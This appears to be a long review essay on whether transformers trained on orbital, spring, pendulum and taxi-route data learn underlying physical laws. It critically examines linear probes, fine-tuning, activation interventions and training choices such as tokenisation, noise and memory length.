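Among the original fine-tuning experiments, only the force-vector test used a single star mass, because its data came from the solar system. To test the size of the force, Vafa and colleagues used random systems whose stars had many different masses. The strange formula with nested sines, which Internò and colleagues attribute to the damage, comes from these systems. The 100 small datasets of the inductive bias probe also drew on random systems. A single star mass therefore can't explain the failures in either of these two tests.

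The explanation is not quite consistent for the solar system either. In an appendix, Internò and colleagues argue that the erasure they observed occurred because the star's mass was constant, so the network did not need to track it. But mass is the quantity they found intact. The scaling of the forces is a better candidate. The rescaled forces vary fairly little in magnitude on most of the solar system's orbits, so a network could ignore distance with little loss of accuracy. It would still need the direction to the Sun, which the fine-tuned network also got wrong. For Jupiter, the correlation between the network's forces and the true ones was about −0.9, which Internò and colleagues interpret as a force pointing away from the Sun.

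The larger problem is that the two methods also learned from different data. The linear probe learned from 10,000 trajectories that covered the range of the pretraining set. Judging by the single star mass, the fine-tuned network learned from the solar system, where the original test provided only 40 to 80 labels in all. So the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 could come from freezing the network, from better data, or from both. To separate these explanations, one could fit the linear probe to the few solar-system labels and fine-tune the whole network gently on the 10,000 varied trajectories.

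The fluid simulations suggest that fine-tuning isn't always so destructive. In the gas layer, the fully fine-tuned network had a correlation of 0.81 with the true energy, close to the frozen probe's 0.83, and symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave 1.48 times the pressure, where the correct factor is 1.5. For the red supergiant, the frozen probe reached 0.91 on three unfamiliar simulations. Its formula included a term for the energy of the gas's bulk motion, which Internò and colleagues treat as a discovery, though internal energy by definition excludes it. Besides making a good model look bad, fine-tuning can hide a failed one, as it did with the supernova. All four networks forecast the supernova badly, and no frozen probe had a correlation above about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the average error from 140% to 18%. Someone who looked only at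 the fine-tuned result would have credited the network with physics it had just learned from the labels.

### Whether readable knowledge is useful knowledge

Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper contains much of one. They want to know how useful a network is for new tasks, and they warn that its internal representations may not reflect how it behaves on new data. On this view, a force that disappears after brief fine-tuning is of little use, even if a probe could read it beforehand, because a scientist who adapts the network to a new question will get the bad answers.

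That reply is fair for fine-tuning, but a scientist can instead freeze the network and fit a linear readout, which takes less compute and, on these results, is much more accurate. The readout does require enough labels and the right layer. In the solar-system test, it would have to fit 769 numbers for each component of the force from at most 80 labels, so many different maps would fit those labels perfectly. Until somebody tries a linear readout on that test, the original question of whether pretraining lets a network learn forces from very few examples remains open for frozen probes.

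Vafa and colleagues also object that a probe's result depends on how the researcher describes the state. In Othello, earlier researchers got different results when they labelled the discs as black or white than when they labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's. The same could happen with gravity. The logarithm of a planet's acceleration is log(GM) − 2 log r, so if a network stored the logarithms of the distance and the star's mass, a linear probe could read the logarithm of the acceleration perfectly but the acceleration itself poorly. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong form of the quantity.

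Networks with similarly high probe scores can also differ greatly in what they can do. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared networks that plan actions in PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Linear probes recovered the state from four of them almost equally well, with R² values of 0.89 or 0.90, but those networks' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A fifth network, whose internal representation had collapsed, had an R² of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time. The probe scores distinguished the collapsed network from the others but did not predict how well the other four would perform.

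## Interventions on the network's activations

A probe can recover a quantity perfectly from a network's activations even if the network does not use that quantity, so some researchers have intervened on the activations instead. They have done this for springs, pendulums, colliding discs and taxi routes, but apparently not yet for the orbital transformer.

### How an interchange works

The researcher first fits a linear probe for the quantity and scales the probe's weights to length one. This gives a direction û in the space of activations. The test then needs two inputs: a target state s, whose forecast is being tested, and a donor state s′, which supplies the replacement value. If h(s) and h(s′) are the activations on the two inputs, the edited activations are

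h(s) + û [û·h(s′) − û·h(s)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the donor's reading along û and the target's. The edit replaces the target's reading with the donor's and leaves everything orthogonal to û unchanged. The remaining layers then run on the edited activations.

Suppose a layer holds exactly three numbers for a pendulum of unit length, mass and gravity: its angle θ, angular velocity ω and energy E = ω²/2 − cos θ. The target is at the bottom of its swing with θ = 0 and ω = 1, so E = −0.5. The donor has θ = 1 and ω = 1.5, so E = 0.585. Replacing the target's E with the donor's changes the target's activations from (0, 1, −0.5) to (0, 1, 0.585), a combination no real pendulum could have.

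If the later layers forecast the next state from θ and ω, the forecast stays the same. If they instead compute how high the pendulum will swing, they must use the energy E, because the pendulum stops where cos θ = −E. The predicted maximum angle then jumps from 60° to 126°.

Liao and Cao repeat the swap for many pairs of states and summarise the results in a score:

τ = corr(Δg, Δφ)

Here Δφ is the donor's true value of the quantity minus the target's, and Δg is the resulting change in a chosen output. A τ near 1 means the output follows the swapped value, and a τ near 0 means it doesn't. The controls are swaps along a random direction and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and both should give a τ of about 0.

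τ is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on the units of the output, which helps when comparing a pendulum with an electrical circuit. But it doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the slope of Δg against Δφ matters too.

### A transformer and a spring

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues used interventions to study how transformers predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and between 2 and 32 activations per sequence position. Each network received the weight's positions and velocities as continuous numbers and predicted the next pair. The natural frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt varied between series, and the network had to infer their effect from the earlier motion.

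The spring law says that the rate of change of the state (x, v) is a fixed matrix A times the state. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard ways to turn this into a forecast:

- A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several earlier moments, using the matrix AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds corrections that contain higher powers of AΔt.
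- The matrix exponential multiplies the current state by e^(AΔt), which gives the next state exactly.

Without damping, the exact method follows the sine wave that solves the spring equation. If ω₀ and Δt are both 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1, its next position and velocity are (0.540, −0.841). A third-order Taylor expansion gives (0.500, −0.833), which is close. With Δt = 3, the exact state is (−0.990, −0.141), but the expansion gives (−3.5, 1.5).

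To decide between the methods, Kantamneni and colleagues looked inside the networks for the matrix that each method needs. They used four criteria, which run from correlation to direct intervention:

1. A linear probe can read the matrix from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the matrix better also forecast better.
3. The matrix explains most of the variation in some layer's activations. This is a probe run backwards, and they call it weak causal evidence, since a network would have little reason to devote a layer to something it doesn't use.
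4. Replacing the activations with values computed from the matrix leaves the network able to forecast, and changing the matrix changes the forecast in the expected way.

They first tried the criteria on a simpler task, predicting y = wx from earlier examples. They edited the activations of 25 networks to make each behave as if w were 0.5. The edit worked fully in four networks, partly in five, and not at all in sixteen. In some networks that encoded the square of w, the edit produced a mixture of 0.5 and −0.5, as one would expect, because both have the same square.

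The results were clearer for the spring. The table shows the scores without damping, then with damping light enough for the weight to keep oscillating.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Link between encoding and performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
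| Share of networks that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

In the undamped case, the matrix exponential did best on all four criteria. After the edit, 18 of the 25 networks still forecast better than guessing the average, and the best errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. When Kantamneni and colleagues computed the matrix for a different time step and inserted it, the forecasts changed accordingly. They also built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real ones. The evidence for those methods may therefore be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

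The conclusion that the transformers probably use something like the matrix exponential is reasonable for the undamped spring, but the comparison somewhat favored that method. The time step ranged up to a full period, and the other two methods are so inaccurate at long steps that an accurate network could hardly have used them. The matrix exponential also has three different varying entries in the undamped case, while the others have two, which gives it a small advantage in explaining the activations.

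The evidence is weak for damped motion, where all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use some other method, or may need less precision because the motion dies away.

A spring is also an easy case because its law is linear, so multiplying any state by one fixed matrix gives the next state. A network can solve for the matrix's four entries using three successive states, each with a position and a velocity. This requires assuming that the same matrix applies throughout, but it doesn't require a force or a differential equation. Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised that transformers trained only on oscillating springs could also forecast springs so heavily damped that they never oscillate. Estimating the matrix would explain this result, because the same method works for both kinds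 of spring.

The shortcut that works for springs does not work for planets. Doubling a spring's displacement and velocity gives another valid motion with the same timing, but doubling the distance and speed of a planet on a circular orbit makes it escape its star. Gravity's effect has to be calculated separately at each distance, so a network that did this would demonstrate an ability that the spring networks could not.

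### Energy that is readable but unused

Liao and Cao later studied nonlinear systems as well as linear ones, and examined conserved quantities, such as energy, instead of numerical methods. Most of their networks are small and receive the full state. For the pendulum, they also trained a small transformer and a GRU (a recurrent network), which both receive a short history of states.

They measured τ in two ways. The first used the network's own forecast of the next state. For the second, they froze the network, trained a new output head on its activations to predict the conserved quantity or something equivalent to it, and measured how the swap changed that head's predictions. For the main pendulum network, they trained the head to predict the turning point of the swing.

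| System and quantity | Probe R² | τ for the next state | τ for the new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum in a transformer, energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Kepler orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Kepler orbit, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Fluid model, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

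Angular momentum per unit of mass is xv_y − yv_x, twice the rate at which the line from the centre sweeps out area. The last row is for Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million weights, which Liao and Cao did not train themselves. In every row, a probe can read the quantity, but swapping it has almost no consistent effect on the forecast.

This is good evidence that a network may not use a quantity even when a probe for it scores highly, but it is poor evidence that the networks haven't learned the law of motion. A correct Newtonian predictor never computes energy, which stays constant as a result of the steps it takes. A network could therefore follow Newton's law exactly and still get a τ of zero for energy.

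For orbits, the usual interpretation may be backwards. A planet's energy fixes the semi-major axis of its ellipse, and its angular momentum fixes how fast it sweeps out area. A Keplerian predictor needs both, so a network that relied on energy and angular momentum would look more Keplerian than Newtonian. The near-zero scores in the Kepler rows don't settle the question, because those networks receive the velocity directly and don't need to fit an ellipse.

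The score of zero could also arise because Liao and Cao track a single coordinate of the forecast, and opposite effects on it can cancel. Suppose the pendulum network did use energy to work out the speed. In the example above, the swap would raise the speed at the bottom of the swing from 1 to 1.78. The velocity would rise by 0.78 if the pendulum was swinging right and fall by 0.78 if it was swinging left. Over an equal mix of left and right swings, τ would be zero even though the network used energy every time.

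The slopes that Liao and Cao publish would cancel in the same way. They are probably right that the forecast is essentially unchanged, since a network that receives angle and velocity does not need the energy. But the average absolute change would be a much better measure.

The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. If the new head is linear and Liao and Cao fit it to the same quantity as the probe, the head and the probe compute the same weighted sum. The swap then changes the head's output by exactly the difference between the probe's two readings, so τ must be about the square root of the probe's R². For the pendulum that is 1, whatever the original network does with energy. Their heads were evidently more complicated, since this rule would give 0.89 for the energy of the Kepler orbit and they report 0.39. Still, the +0.97 mostly shows that a head trained to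 output an energy-related quantity depends on energy.

The paper's title, *The Objective Decides*, goes further than this comparison supports, because the original network's objective never changed. A separate result on waves is more persuasive because it comes from separate networks trained for the two tasks. Energy was readable with an R² of 0.99 from the network trained to output it, but only 0.13 from the one trained to forecast the next state. This supports the idea that networks learn to represent what their task rewards, but it also means that the forecasting network for waves is not an example of energy being readable but unused.

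Several of the numbers should be treated with caution. The central-force and Kepler rows use the same inverse-square law, yet τ for angular momentum with the new head is 1.00 for central force and 0.35 for Kepler. Liao and Cao attribute the difficulty of the Kepler case partly to chaos, but two bodies under gravity don't move chaotically. An appendix gives a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible. A more conservative estimate in the same appendix lowers the pendulum's value from +0.97 to +0.17, which is still distinguishable from zero.

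### Does the score predict failure in new conditions?

Liao and Cao also tested whether it matters in practice that a network uses a quantity it encodes. They examined twelve networks on a separate task, where a network could rely on a misleading cue instead of the relevant quantity during training. A probe recovered the quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. But when the cue stopped working, six networks failed, with an average accuracy of 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00.

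The τ for the new head minus the τ for the network's own output separated the two groups. This difference averaged −0.13 in the networks that failed and +0.66 in those that succeeded, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. But with two tight clusters of six networks, any score that separates the clusters has a correlation close to 1, even if it can't rank the networks within a cluster.

Liao and Cao also interpret the difference in opposite ways. For the pendulum, where it is 0.98, they take a large value as a sign that the network represents energy without using it. In the cue experiment, they take a large value as a sign that the network does use the relevant quantity. The experiment demonstrates well that probes can miss a harmful shortcut, but the score needs one consistent definition before anyone could apply it to orbits.

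### The missing orbital experiment

A better test would change a quantity in the network's activations that a Newtonian predictor needs: the planet's acceleration, its distance from the star, or GM. No such experiment on the orbital transformer appears to have been published by early December 2026. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, and Internò and colleagues read the force from its frozen activations. Liu and colleagues used probes to study how context window length affects what a network encodes. Christou and colleagues changed the simulated systems, for instance by adding planets that don't pull on one another, which changes the activations only through the input.

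The experiment looks feasible, and changing GM would separate the two kinds of predictor more clearly than one might expect. Consider a planet on a circular orbit 10 AU from a star like the Sun, observed every six months. It moves about 0.99 AU, or 70 bins, between observations. Suppose the researcher swaps in the GM of a star twice as heavy:

| How the network predicts | Expected change in the next position |
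|---|---|
| Computes the acceleration from GM | 6.9 bins closer to the star |
| Keeps the ellipse and gets its timing from GM | about 29 bins further along the orbit |
| Keeps the ellipse and a stored period | none |

The second row follows from Kepler's third law, which implies that a planet on the same orbit around a star twice as heavy moves √2 times as fast. All these shifts are large compared with the network's usual error of about one bin. The weekly sequences would not suit this test, because at weekly intervals gravity's effect at 10 AU is far smaller than a bin.

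A null result would again be weak evidence, because the transformer may recover the original GM from earlier moments that the researcher didn't edit. The edit should cover those moments too. The probe's direction must also be accurate, and the published force probe misses about a sixth of the variation. But a shift of the right size and direction would be the strongest evidence so far that the transformer applies a law of motion.

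*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes the closest design. Its transformer forecasts a dynamical system from past states and a parameter of the system's equation. The experimenters run the network twice on the same past states with two different parameters, r and r′. They then take what one layer's attention adds to the final position in the second run and insert it into the first. The score is

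R = 1 − (average squared gap between the patched forecast and the r′ forecast) / (average squared gap between the r and r′ forecasts)

A score of 1 means the patch reproduces the parameter's whole effect, and 0 means it brings the forecast no closer. R compares complete forecasts, so opposite effects can't cancel as they can in τ.

The design would need one change for orbits. Its network receives the parameter as an input, so the past states can stay fixed while the parameter varies. The orbital transformer has to infer GM from the orbit, so two different values of GM can't share a complete history. The researcher could instead choose pairs of planets that orbit stars of different masses but share their last two positions, then swap the activations at those positions.

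### Editing a rollout

Two studies from August 2026 edited a network's internal state and followed the effects over many steps. Both used recurrent networks, which carry their state from one step to the next without reprocessing earlier inputs, which could undo the edit.

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* looked for energy in DreamerV3 without using the true energy. It searched for a combination of 1,819 simple terms in the network's internal state that stayed constant along each trajectory but differed between trajectories. In three networks trained on undamped pendulums, the result had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy. Six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, so a fairly high correlation doesn't require training. The same search found no comparable constant in networks trained on damped pendulums, which don't conserve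 energy.

To correct the drift in this quantity during a rollout, the author nudged it back towards its starting value C₀ at every step:

new state = state − α (C − C₀) ∇C/|∇C|²

Here C is the current value of the learned quantity, ∇C is the direction in which it grows fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the highest strength tested, the error over 50 steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Random constraints of the same general form usually made the error much larger, with a median increase of 54%.

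The benefit was modest and not always specific to energy. In one of the three networks, seven of the twenty random constraints also reduced the error, the best by 22%. In the other two networks, no random constraint did better than the learned quantity on the study's main measure, which compares the effect across all the strengths tested.

This result need not contradict the pendulum experiment of Liao and Cao, in which changing the energy had no effect, because the two edits are different. Liao and Cao changed a linear reading of energy, possibly without disturbing the angle and velocity that the network used. The correction in DreamerV3 moves a state back to a curved surface of constant energy, which can change its angle or velocity. It could therefore improve the forecasts of a network that uses only angle and velocity, so it doesn't show that DreamerV3 computes with energy.

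Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a network's activations once and then let it run without further changes. Their simulation has two discs that move in a box and can collide. The network receives noisy measurements of the discs and keeps an internal state of 192 numbers. Its training data included ordinary trajectories and others in which one component of a disc's velocity suddenly changed.

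To find the edit, they compared the network's internal state with and without a velocity change in 1,024 cases and extracted the main directions in which the two states differed. They then fitted a linear map that takes the discs' current state and the requested change and produces an edit along those directions. At test time, they applied the edit once, and the network then forecast twelve steps without further observations.

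Edits restricted to one or two directions failed, but four directions were enough. Two discs in a plane have four velocity components between them, so four is a plausible number, although Liu and Chen don't interpret the directions individually. To check the result, Liu and Chen trained three new networks. Two passed every main test, and the third missed the threshold on trajectories without collisions, where 71% of its forecasts met all the criteria and 80% were required. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

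Edits along the same four directions also worked when they changed both velocity components of a disc at once, even though Liu and Chen had fitted the map only to changes in one component at a time. In the networks trained as described above, about 90% of the resulting forecasts met the criteria, compared with 97% when the network received the changed velocity as an observation. Liu and Chen estimated that less than 3% of the edit's effect remained in the four directions after one step, because the network's dynamics spread it through the rest of the internal state.

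The networks evidently use their representation of velocity, and they can continue from a velocity that the researcher inserted, which they could not do by copying the recorded path. But velocity is part of the state rather than the law, and suddenly changing it only moves the discs onto another trajectory of a familiar kind. The change resembles the brief kick to a planet, from which a good curve-fitter can recover, and the network had seen such changes in training.

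Liu and Chen also edited position. The edited networks met the basic accuracy target every time, but so did networks with no edit or a random edit, apparently because the shifts in position were too small for the target to detect. Without these controls, the position edits would have appeared to work every time.

The distinction between state and law also applies to larger video models. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) edited the activations of video diffusion models as they generated a rolling ball. In cases where the ball would have rolled left, the edit pushed the activations along a probe's direction for "right". In every model tested, the ball changed direction far more often than with a control edit. The models therefore use that representation of the ball's direction, but this doesn't show that they learned the law of motion, because the same law applies whichever way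 the ball rolls.

### The taxi network with a hidden map

An example from outside physics shows how much an intervention can change what researchers conclude about a network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. Their data represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them.

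The networks almost always predicted legal turns but did badly on stricter tests. One test, called compression, uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any legal continuation of one route is also legal for the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both, but these networks often didn't. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the generated routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. Forced detours also made the networks much less reliable. The researchers concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map.

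In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the network trained on random walks, the most accurate of the original set. They averaged its activations at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. They used these directions to identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this position. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, next to its destination. Another intersection, T, is also next to the destination, but reaching it from T takes a different turn. They subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that was correct from T. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when they used random intersections.

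For the streets, they inserted an intersection's activation direction, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction became most active next. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of the connections and in the top five for 93%. They also found a representation of which way the destination lay. Changing it steered the taxi, and removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

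The failures came mainly from interference. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of effectively about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. On familiar kinds of routes, the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough to dominate. In the 2024 tests, however, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with about nine in training. Late in a long route that is still far from its destination, the true signal weakens, the direction for a wrong intersection becomes active, and the network predicts a turn that is illegal at the taxi's true position.

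Further interventions support this explanation. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of long routes without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on routes with detours from 63% to 72%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1, so many failures remain.

Results on the compression test depended heavily on the difficulty of the route. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away and left the two routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network still had the right position at the start of the continuation but lost it later.

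Intersections with the same legal turns also tend to be represented by similar directions. Vafa and colleagues later found this kind of grouping by next moves with their inductive bias probe and treated it as a sign of an incomplete world model. In the taxi network, it coexists with a detailed map and limits the damage from errors, because when the network represents the wrong intersection, the turn it predicts is often still legal at the right one.

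The 2024 verdict is better supported for the networks trained on shortest paths. Position could be read with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections in one of these networks and 17% in another, which was trained on routes with slightly varied street lengths. Both failed almost every detour. The random-walk network was also unreliable on detours. The distinction between a missing map and a fading position signal may not matter to a user who needs a route, but it is crucial for understanding what the network learned.

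The orbital transformer could also contain the right quantities but fail when a new task or unfamiliar input disturbs them. The taxi result makes that more plausible, but Manhattan's streets follow no short formula, so a network has to store them as thousands of separate facts and succeeds if it stores them accurately. An orbital network could likewise store a separate rule for each region of space and star mass. Swapping one planet's state for another's might then produce the right forecast throughout the training range, even though the network had no single law of gravity.

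## Changing the training: tokens, noise and the length of memory

Fine-tuning, probes and interventions all start from a trained network. Liu and colleagues instead trained new networks on simpler data and changed in turn how the network receives positions, whether those positions contain noise, and how many of them it can use. After the last change, a linear probe could recover the force almost perfectly.

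Liu and colleagues released the work as a preprint in February 2026, and a version followed at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint makes bolder claims, such as that a few basic design decisions determine whether a network becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist", a phrase the conference abstract drops. The abstract also says that tokens may scatter neighbouring points when training or data is insufficient, so tokens might work with more of either. In both versions, they claim that the right law is "impossible to learn" without suitable inductive biases, which is more than their experiments show.

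### Bins without a map

A transformer represents each bin by an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In the orbital network of Vafa and colleagues, each list has 768 numbers. Liu and colleagues took the released network and fitted a linear map from each bin's embedding to its true coordinate, with an R² of about 0.86 for both axes. Because the bins cover 100 AU, this R² means a typical error of 11 AU, or about 750 bins. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quadrant.

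Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal-breaker, because a network can't compute gravity without an accurate distance. But the same network predicts the next position to within about a bin, so it must distinguish positions far more finely than the linear map does. They concede that it might store them nonlinearly. For example, each embedding could hold the sine and cosine of the coordinate at wavelengths of 100, 50, 33 and 25 AU. Every bin would then have its own code, from which later layers could compute the exact position, but the best linear map would have an R² of only 0.87.

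To find out when a better map forms, they used a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits: sine waves of varying amplitude, frequency and phase, with 100 points each. They trained small transformers with two layers and 32-number embeddings, and varied the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V. The results closely fit

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

so more data improves the map and more bins make it worse. Take 102,400 tokens, the largest dataset in the fit. With 1,024 bins, the formula gives 1 − R² = 0.0091, and the map typically misplaces a bin by 28 bins. With 128 bins, 1 − R² falls to 0.00057 and the typical error is less than one bin. Getting the same R² with 1,024 bins would take about 11 times as much data.

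Fewer bins also mean coarser positions. With Vafa and colleagues' data, 128 bins would each be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's orbit would span only about three of them. Liu and colleagues accordingly found that forecasts were best with an intermediate number of bins, and that the best number rose with the amount of data.

The formula holds only over a narrow range. For the original orbital network, trained on 20 billion tokens with 7,000 bins, it predicts a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth. The measured value, 0.14, is more than a million times larger. Orbits differ from sine waves, but the gains also slowed markedly in sine-wave runs with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens.

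The probe also inflates R² slightly for small vocabularies. Even if the embeddings were random, a linear map with 32 weights would explain about half the variation with 64 bins, but only 3% with 1,024. This could account for a factor of two in 1 − R² between the smallest and largest vocabularies in the fit, but the formula gives a factor of 40, so most of the effect must come from the embeddings.

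### Noise in the past positions

A network that receives continuous coordinates doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates but found that bins worked better. To see why, Liu and colleagues simulated single planets around a fixed Sun, with GM equal to 1, semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8. They recorded 100 positions per planet, 0.2 time units apart, gave the network the first 50 and had it generate the rest. A network trained on exact positions made small errors at first, but they grew as it took its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity.

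Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training and keep the exact next position as the target:

L = Σ |next position − f(past positions + σ × noise)|²

The network then learns to take a correct step from slightly wrong inputs, as a rollout requires. A noise level of σ = 0.1 worked best, since errors still built up with less noise and more noise obscured too much of the signal. Once Liu and colleagues had tuned the noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every data size they tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could lose to the best token networks when data were plentiful, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

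The comparison may still put the token networks at somewhat of a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues tuned the number of bins for these networks, but they describe adding noise only for the continuous ones. Token networks might also forecast better if training sometimes shifted the past positions in their input by a few bins. The experiment is therefore better evidence that noise helps networks that use continuous coordinates than that tokens are inferior.

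A σ of 0.1 is a lot of noise for these orbits. At a distance of 1 from the Sun, gravity moves the next position by only 0.04, whereas the second difference of three noisy positions has an error of about 0.24. A predictor must combine many positions to forecast accurately from such data, whatever law it follows. The noise therefore makes a network with a long memory more likely to fit the whole orbit.

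### Two positions or a hundred

In their third experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the context window from 2 positions to 100. They chose 2 as the minimum because, with a short time step and a fixed GM, Newton's equation gives the next position from the last two. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse: its two semi-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points to the planet's closest approach. The table shows the best R² from any layer and, in brackets, the typical error as a share of the spread.

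| Positions in the window | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 (3%) | about 0.9 (32%) |
| 100 | about 0.9 (32%) | 0.998 (4%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory makes the transformer Newtonian and a long one makes it Keplerian. The main text describes a phase transition between the two, and Liu calls it sharp in a blog post, but the appendix describes networks that become progressively more Keplerian as the window grows. (One caption there has the effect the wrong way round.)

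The longer window also gave better forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. The network with the most readable force therefore gave the worst forecasts, and choosing the window by forecast accuracy would have ruled it out.

In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, a transformer learned simple rules such as the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), in which each value depends only on the one before. It did better with a shorter memory. Its forecasts had the right period in 73.7% of the reference cases when it was given four past states, and in 24.5% when it was given 255. But 255 states is far longer than the sequences it had trained on, so the gap may exist only because it handles unfamiliar lengths badly.

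### Is the two-position network Newtonian?

The two-position network's force score is impressive because measuring an acceleration takes three positions. With only two, the network can't measure the force from its input, so it must have learned how the force depends on the planet's position. That dependence isn't close to linear. By a rough estimate, a linear map directly from the two positions would explain only about half of the variation in the force.

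But the task is easier than learning gravity in general, because GM is always 1 and the network never has to infer the star's mass. The obvious next experiment, which Liu and colleagues did not run, is to vary the star's mass, allow three positions, and check whether the force read from the network doubles when GM does.

A window of two positions doesn't rule out a Keplerian method either. Two positions, the time between them and GM also determine the ellipse (finding it is called Lambert's problem). A Keplerian method would work better on some of these orbits, because the time step is too long for Newton's stepping rule. The most elongated of the small orbits pass within 0.1 of the Sun, where the rule would move the planet by 4 units in one step, more than the length of the whole orbit. A network that forecasts these passages well must do something more elaborate than add one step's worth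 of gravity.

The two scores of about 0.9 are also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison. Even an untrained network might combine continuous inputs in ways that let a linear probe recover much of the force or the ellipse. If an untrained network also scored 0.9, each trained network would have learned only one description, and its score on the other would not be a result of training, whereas if it scored 0.3, both trained networks would have learned much of both descriptions.

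The force score also depends heavily on close passages. Averaged over full orbits, the quarter of orbits with eccentricities above 0.6 supply about 60% of the total squared force. A network could therefore represent the force well almost everywhere and still score 0.9 because it is inaccurate near the Sun. This is another reason not to treat the 100-position network's score as evidence that it doesn't represent forces, and it makes "impossible to learn" look too strong.

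All of this evidence comes from linear probes. Liu and colleagues didn't overwrite the force encoded in either network to see whether the forecast changed. They acknowledge that their method shows only implicit knowledge and requires the researcher to choose in advance what to look for. Without that test, the safest reading is that memory length changes which quantities are easy to read from the network.

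The result also concerns next-state rather than next-token prediction. Liu writes that Vafa and colleagues' transformer is learning a Keplerian model, but adds that this ignores the details of tokenisation. The ellipse scores come from different networks, which used continuous coordinates, one time step and one value of GM. Nobody appears to have probed the original network for the shape of the ellipse, so it might be Keplerian, or it might use different methods for different orbits.

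A two-position test with tokens would be feasible on the simpler data. If 1,024 bins covered coordinates from −4 to 4, gravity would move a planet at distance 1 by about five bins per step, which is easy to detect. In the weekly sequences of Vafa and colleagues, gravity would move most planets by far less than one bin per step, so a network limited to two positions would have little chance of succeeding.

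Liu argues in the post that strict limits on memory are undesirable for tasks that need long-term consistency, such as generating video. He suggests restricting only some of a transformer's attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier positions) to recent positions. He also recommends training on more varied tasks, so that a method that works only for closed orbits would no longer be enough.

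### A coarse map and a readable force

The 11 AU errors in the embeddings seem to conflict with the results of Internò and colleagues, who read the force from block 9 of a similar network with a correlation of 0.91. But Liu and colleagues examined the released network, while Internò and colleagues trained their own, and its embeddings might contain a better map. The embeddings are also only the input to the first layer, and later layers can decode a position that the embeddings store nonlinearly and combine it with hundreds of earlier positions.

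Even a coarse map would give a fairly high correlation. If a network represented only the planet's quadrant, much like the four clouds in the embeddings, it could predict a diagonal arrow of fixed length from that quadrant towards the star. The arrow's components would have a correlation of 0.90 with those of an arrow pointing exactly at the star. If Internò and colleagues rescaled their forces as in the original test, the quadrant alone would give a correlation of about 0.8.

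The two findings are therefore compatible. The network's embeddings are a poor linear map of the planet's position, its deeper layers contain a rough version of the force, and its forecasts are more accurate than either would suggest. Fitting probes for the planet's coordinates at every layer could show where the accuracy comes from. If the error fell from 11 AU in the embeddings to a fraction of an AU by the middle of the network, the poor embeddings would matter little.

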